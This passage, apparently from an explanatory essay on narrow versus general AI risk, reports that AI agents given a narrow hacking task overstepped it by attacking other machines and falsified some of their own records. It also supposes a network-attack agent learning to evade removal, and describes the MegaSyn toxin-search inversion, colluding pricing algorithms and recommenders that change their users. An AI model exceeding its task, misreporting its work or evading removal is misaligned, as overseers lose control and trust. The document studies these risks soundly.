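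METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of what they did. It relies on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced its actions. The records were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report, which drew partly on METR's investigation.

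Even with these uncertainties, the incident is strong evidence that giving a general agent a narrow task does not confine it to that task. Retrieving a flag from one piece of software is about as narrow a goal as winning one game of chess. The agents went far beyond it because they could apply knowledge of how tests and computer networks work and take actions that affected other machines.

A chess engine lacks the knowledge and the actions needed to cheat. In a hopeless position, Stockfish searches for the move that delays defeat the longest, plays it and eventually loses. It cannot read a paper about how the tournament records its results, or ask another copy of Stockfish for help.

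The incident is also weaker evidence about general models that play games than about those that carry out hacking tasks. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, so they were already using the skills the attack required. A model asked to play chess has less reason to start hacking and would probably do so less often. How much less often depends on what else it can do on the computer and whether its training rewarded it for winning by other means.

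## As of 2026: which narrow systems carry risk

A chess engine models only the board, and its moves affect nothing else. A good chess move is useless to anyone who wants to hurt people. Many other narrow systems lack one or more of these protections. A protein-design program can be as specialised as Stockfish, but a laboratory can make the proteins it designs. A pricing program may model only prices and sales, but customers pay the prices it sets.

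### Five questions to ask

The disputes over game-playing programs suggest five questions for judging other narrow systems:

- What does its objective measure? In chess, the score is exactly what people want from the program, but in Wiener's war game it was not.
- What do its inputs let it model? A system cannot plan around people, computers or its own off switch if it has no information about them.
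- What do its outputs reach? The number of outputs matters less than what they can affect.
- Do its developers select it on results in the live world? Real customers, markets and networks respond in ways that a simulator may leave out, so selection can reward a side effect that nobody has noticed.
- What is its output worth to someone who means harm?

The value of the output to an attacker determines the risk of misuse. The other answers are mainly relevant to whether the system's own optimisation could cause harm.

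| System | Objective measures | Inputs describe | Outputs reach | Selected on live results? | Worth to an attacker | Does more optimisation raise the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Result of a game | The board | The board | Only in games | None | No |
| Theorem prover | Whether a checker accepts a proof | Mathematical statements | A file containing a proof | No | Little | Hardly ever |
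| Molecule generator | Predicted properties of a molecule | Chemical structures | A list for chemists | Rarely | High | Through misuse |
| Biological design tool | Predicted biological function | Proteins or genomes | Designs a laboratory could make | Rarely | Potentially very high | Through misuse |
| Pricing or trading algorithm | Profit | Prices and rivals' behaviour | A real market | Often | Moderate | Yes, by itself, though the harm is mostly financial |
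| Recommender | Clicks or viewing time | Users' behaviour | What millions of people see | Yes | Moderate | Yes, by itself, if changing users pays |
| Air-combat pilot | Simulated fights won | Aircraft positions and speeds | An aircraft and perhaps its weapons | Rarely | High | Mainly through deployment |
| Network-attack agent | Computers captured | A network and its weaknesses | Any machine it can connect to | Sometimes | Very high | Yes, by itself, on a live network |

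These answers describe typical versions of each system, and a different design can change the answer. For example, a pricing program that only suggests prices to a manager has less reach than one that sets them.

Theorem provers are the narrow systems most like a chess engine. The MIRI employee in the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals* guessed that most provers are "basically safe" even under large optimisation pressure. The employee had not looked into it, however, and could imagine ways of building a prover that might generalise dangerously.

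A prover's training may reward any proof that a checking program accepts. If the checker has a bug, training can reward false proofs that exploit it, and stronger optimisation can find rarer bugs. This could be serious if engineers relied on such a proof to show that a train's brakes always work, although the prover would still have produced only a file of mathematics. A prover that starts as a general language model and can run commands while it works is much more like the agents that attacked Hugging Face than like Stockfish.

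### Drug-discovery software that searched for poisons

In 2020, an international conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, prepared for the talk by trying such misuse themselves. Their program, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores them by their predicted effects. The company normally used toxicity data to steer the program away from harmful molecules, but Urbina and Ekins had it look for them instead.

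Such a change can be as small as reversing one sign. Suppose a program scores each molecule by its predicted usefulness minus its predicted toxicity. In an invented example, molecule A has 8 for usefulness and 1 for toxicity, so it scores 7. Molecule B has 7 and 9, so it scores −2. If somebody adds the toxicity instead of subtracting it, A scores 9 and B scores 16. The search works exactly as before but now ranks B first. A similar change of sign would have made Samuel's checkers program play to lose its pieces.

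Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met the company's toxicity threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with the result and did not refine the list or test any of the molecules.

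The danger came from the people who chose MegaSyn's objective. With the original objective, more optimisation would have made it better at avoiding poisons. But better software is also more useful to someone who reverses the objective, so improvements can increase the risk of misuse even though the program has no aims of its own.

The experiment did not show that anyone could turn the list into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not be possible in practice. The toxicity scores were only predictions, and a search for the highest scores tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates, so some of the 40,000 may be much less toxic than predicted. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought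 that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up attempts to make a weapon.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools do similar work with proteins, genes and viruses. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call them "narrow but highly capable". They are the clearest case of narrow systems that could contribute to a catastrophe, because a pathogen, unlike a poison, can copy itself and spread after someone releases it.

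The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed case-by-case assessment. The other 29 received neither rating. A Red rating reflects what a person could do with a tool and doesn't imply that anyone has misused it. RAND is now building a public website that will keep the ratings up to date, with more detailed assessments available only to governments.

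Turning a design into a working pathogen is very difficult. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered three harmful uses of AI: designing molecules such as toxins, making existing pathogens more virulent, and designing a virus from scratch. It concluded that the tools of the time could not design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, largely because the necessary data did not exist. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had designed working viruses with AI models trained on genomes. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers used a simple, well-studied virus as a template. The announcement shows that AI tools are becoming more capable, but human pathogens are much harder to design.

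Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, matched the kinds of laboratory research that already worry governments with AI capabilities that might have the same results. Scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the paper's examples. The paper recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release instead of checking them against a list of known pathogens, because a new design might not resemble any of them.

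As with MegaSyn, more optimisation makes these tools more dangerous by making them more useful to an attacker. A protein-design tool has no information about its operators and gains nothing by resisting shutdown. The risk changes when a general AI agent operates the tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, examines this combination in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The agent can plan experiments, run other software and remember the results, while the tool provides specialist skill that the agent may lack. The combined system isn't narrow even though the tool is, so rating the tool on its own could miss much of the risk.

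### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A pricing algorithm's own optimisation can cause harm that nobody intends. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two competing firms. Each firm used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong found to be safely interruptible, to choose among 15 prices. Each algorithm could see the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round, and its reward was its own firm's profit. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

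Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

$\bar{\pi}$ is a firm's average profit after training. $\pi^N$ is its profit if each firm sets the price that earns it the most in a single round, given the other's price, and $\pi^M$ is its profit if the two firms act as one monopolist. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means perfect collusion.

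The algorithms typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the basic version of the market, a firm earns about 0.22 per round under competition and 0.34 under monopoly. At a score of 0.85, it earns about 0.32, over 40% more than under competition, because customers pay higher prices.

The algorithms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to lower its price for a single round, the other lowered its price too. Both then gradually returned to the old price over the next several rounds. The punishment made undercutting a rival unprofitable overall, because a brief gain was followed by a loss.

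This matters for the chess question because the objective accurately measured the profit the firms wanted but left out the effect on customers. The algorithms started with no pricing strategy and learned to collude only through training, so more optimisation caused the harm without any misuse.

However, the learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the strategy might then fail if real competitors behaved differently.

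Some evidence comes from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations that had competitors but not at local monopolies. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. This is consistent with collusion, but the researchers could not inspect the software, so the study does not show that the programs had learned the punishment strategy.

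In financial markets, better learning could sometimes reduce the harm. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated trading algorithms reached collusive profits in two ways. Some punished aggressive trading, much like the pricing algorithms. Others stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses and never learned that it would have been profitable. More thorough learning might correct that mistake and restore competition.

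Trading software can also do a lot of damage without learning anything, simply because it is fast and has access to a live market. In August 2012, a faulty software update at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender chooses which videos, posts or products to show people. Developers usually train it on clicks or viewing time. It can raise these figures by showing users things they already like, but it could also do so by changing what they like or driving away people who rarely click.

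Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding the system only for the next click can fail to prevent this if another selection process operates on top of the training. In a simplified version of their test, a recommender picks one of two options every day. Option A brings one extra click today, while option B brings none today but three extra clicks tomorrow. A system that maximises only today's clicks should always choose A, because yesterday's choice has already determined whether it gets the three extra clicks today.

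Now suppose the developers train 20 copies at once and regularly replace the worst performers with copies of the best. A copy that always chooses A gets one extra click a day, while one that keeps choosing B soon gets three. The selection process therefore keeps the copies that choose B, even though each copy's own reward covers only a single day. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection sometimes produced such behaviour, as did ordinary Q-learning in some conditions. In a simple simulation of content recommendation, systems under strong selection gained by changing which users they had and what those users wanted.

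The remedy was to move the copies regularly between groups of users. If a copy chooses B, the extra clicks then go to whichever copy serves those users next, so selection no longer rewards the choice. The systems passed the tests with this change. But a company would have to know it needed the remedy, and a copy could still benefit if its users' preferences stayed changed until it returned to them.

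Experiments on real platforms have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X over ten days, which moved their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

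So the order of a feed can influence people, at least slightly. Neither experiment shows that a recommender has learned to change its users because the change helps it meet its objective. But recommenders have almost everything that such learning requires. They observe people, affect what those people see and train on how they respond. A chess engine does none of this, so a recommender is more concerning even if it is much worse at its task.

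### Air-combat pilots and network-attack agents

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, an agent from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulation helped it by providing exact information about the other aircraft, which a pilot in a real fight doesn't have. The agent also favoured head-on gun attacks, which air force safety rules forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. A program that gets points for hits and has no fear of a collision will take risks like this that a person would avoid.

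DARPA then moved to real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the tests, which suggests that simulators leave out a lot. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but did not have to take over.

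In 2025, the defence company Helsing and the aircraft maker Saab tested an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and advised the pilot on board when to fire. Two prototypes of uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters also first flew that year. US military policy requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean approving each shot.

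More training in a simulator makes an air-combat agent better at winning simulated fights. It becomes dangerous to people outside the simulator when someone installs it in an armed aircraft. Its skill can then make errors in how it is scored more harmful, as in Wiener's war game. If the score gives nothing for sparing a civilian airliner, improving the agent's flying will not make it more careful around one.

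A network-attack agent is different because its task is to take over computers. In 2021, Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, in which a learning agent tries to capture machines on a simulated network. The agent can exploit weaknesses in a machine it already controls, attack another machine, or log in with stolen passwords, and it earns rewards for capturing valuable machines. Because the network is simulated, nothing the agent learns to do there affects a real computer.

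Each machine that a network-attack agent captures raises its score and gives it another place to attack from. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out that breaking into computers could help it, as Omohundro's chess robot would have. If its developers connect it to real networks and train it on the results, more optimisation will directly improve its ability to spread. An agent rewarded for keeping control of machines could also learn to evade attempts to remove it, without any concept of itself or wish to survive.

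Such a program could do harm without much skill. The Morris worm of 1988, which did not learn, spread through the early internet and disabled an estimated 6,000 computers. Its creator tried to limit how often it reinfected the same machine but set the limit far too loosely, so copies piled up and overloaded the machines. A learning agent with the same access could be worse, because it could adapt when somebody fixed the weakness it was using.

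### Whether specialised tools will stay specialised

Several of these systems are already superhuman at their tasks without having the wider aims of Omohundro's robot. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that this could remain true even of extremely capable AI. People want help with particular tasks, such as translating a book or designing an engine, and developers can build a separate service for each one, with limited time and computing power. A translation service can be far better than any human translator without making long-term plans.

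Drexler applied this to AI research too. He proposed that specialised services could design networks, prepare data and run tests, with people deciding what to build next. AI development could then speed up greatly without a single self-improving agent, which many people fear would become impossible to control. He also separated learning from competence. A system may need a vast amount of training to become good at a task, but once trained it can do the task without learning anything more, as AlphaZero does.

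In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman say they think most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals, whose products, such as software or a bridge design, people can judge on their own merits. They argue that superior intelligence gives less of an advantage over longer periods, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have a decisive advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

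The claim that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals" is too strong, because a system with a short-term objective can still be selected for its long-term results. Krueger and colleagues gave their recommenders a short-term reward, and selection still favoured copies that invested in the future.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) challenged the idea that people will be content with AI tools that only give advice. The pressure he describes to turn tools into agents comes mostly from people who want better results, so the "want" in the title is figurative. A tool has to wait for someone to read its advice and act on it, and in trading this delay would make it useless. A company that lets its system act will often beat one that does not, even if both systems are equally clever.

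Gwern also argued that agents will be better at thinking, not only at acting. A system can learn faster if it chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time. These are all actions, so a developer who wants the most intelligent tool has a reason to let it make more of these choices.

Google's data centres are an example of the first kind of pressure. In 2016, a DeepMind system recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. Staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 a new version controlled the equipment directly. Its energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over several months as it collected more data. But it could choose only among settings that the operators had approved as safe, and they could take back control at any time.

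The cooling system became an agent without becoming a general one, which weakens Gwern's argument as a reason to fear narrow systems. AlphaZero already chooses which positions to calculate further, but all its choices are about chess positions. Giving a system more control over its own thinking does not automatically give it information about people or access to a network. Somebody has to add those, and a chess programmer has little reason to.

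For many other products, companies have a strong reason to build general agents. An agent that can read documents, run programs and send messages is easier to sell than a separate service for each job. Drexler showed that people could get a great deal from specialised systems, but not that they would stop there. OpenAI was using general agents even for hacking tasks by 2026. Gwern's prediction has held up better on whether companies would build general agents.

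### How the law treats narrow systems

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because it considers them signs that a model can do many different things. It acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect measure of this range of abilities.

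One of its examples is a model trained specifically for chess or video games with $10^{24}$ FLOP. Such a model is not general-purpose if it cannot generate text, speech, images or video and is competent only at a narrow set of tasks. AlphaGo Zero, at roughly $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, would therefore fall outside the rules despite exceeding the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. That presumption would not cover a pure chess model, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

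The exclusion therefore applies however much compute is used, but it depends on what the model can do. Under the guidelines, a model that fails the rough test but exceptionally can perform a wide range of tasks still counts as general-purpose. If enough optimisation somehow gave a chess network broad abilities, the rules would cover it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

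This is a sensible way to treat chess engines, but a narrow system can still be unsafe. Other laws cover some of the gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks from their recommenders. Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices, but algorithms that separately learn to keep prices high may never make an agreement. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so an AI air-combat pilot can fall outside it however dangerous it is.

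Biological models have lost some of the oversight they briefly had in the United States. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. This threshold matches the one in the European test, but the order applied it to the kind of data that makes a narrow model dangerous. Pannu and colleagues report that developers have since built genome models above the threshold, but that the new administration revoked the order in January 2025. They add that the EU's Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

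The newer American rules mostly apply when somebody tries to make a physical organism. The July *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. It covers a plan to create or modify a dangerous pathogen even if the design came from a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including building software that could design new pathogens, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also set up a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

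A policy the White House added in November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, and calls on Congress to include them.

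Screening DNA orders makes sense for systems that are dangerous mainly through misuse, because a design cannot infect anyone until someone makes it, and screening works whichever tool produced the design. But screening software compares orders with sequences already known to be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the US standards agency, NIST, that current screening might not detect new sequences designed by AI. Better design tools could therefore make screening less effective.

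Some proposals would restrict the tools as well. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures that RAND recommended in August, including protection for biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. Restricting these tools and datasets would slow some useful research. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel work on DNA screening in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She expects American rules to influence suppliers elsewhere, because companies that want to sell to American laboratories will have to follow them.
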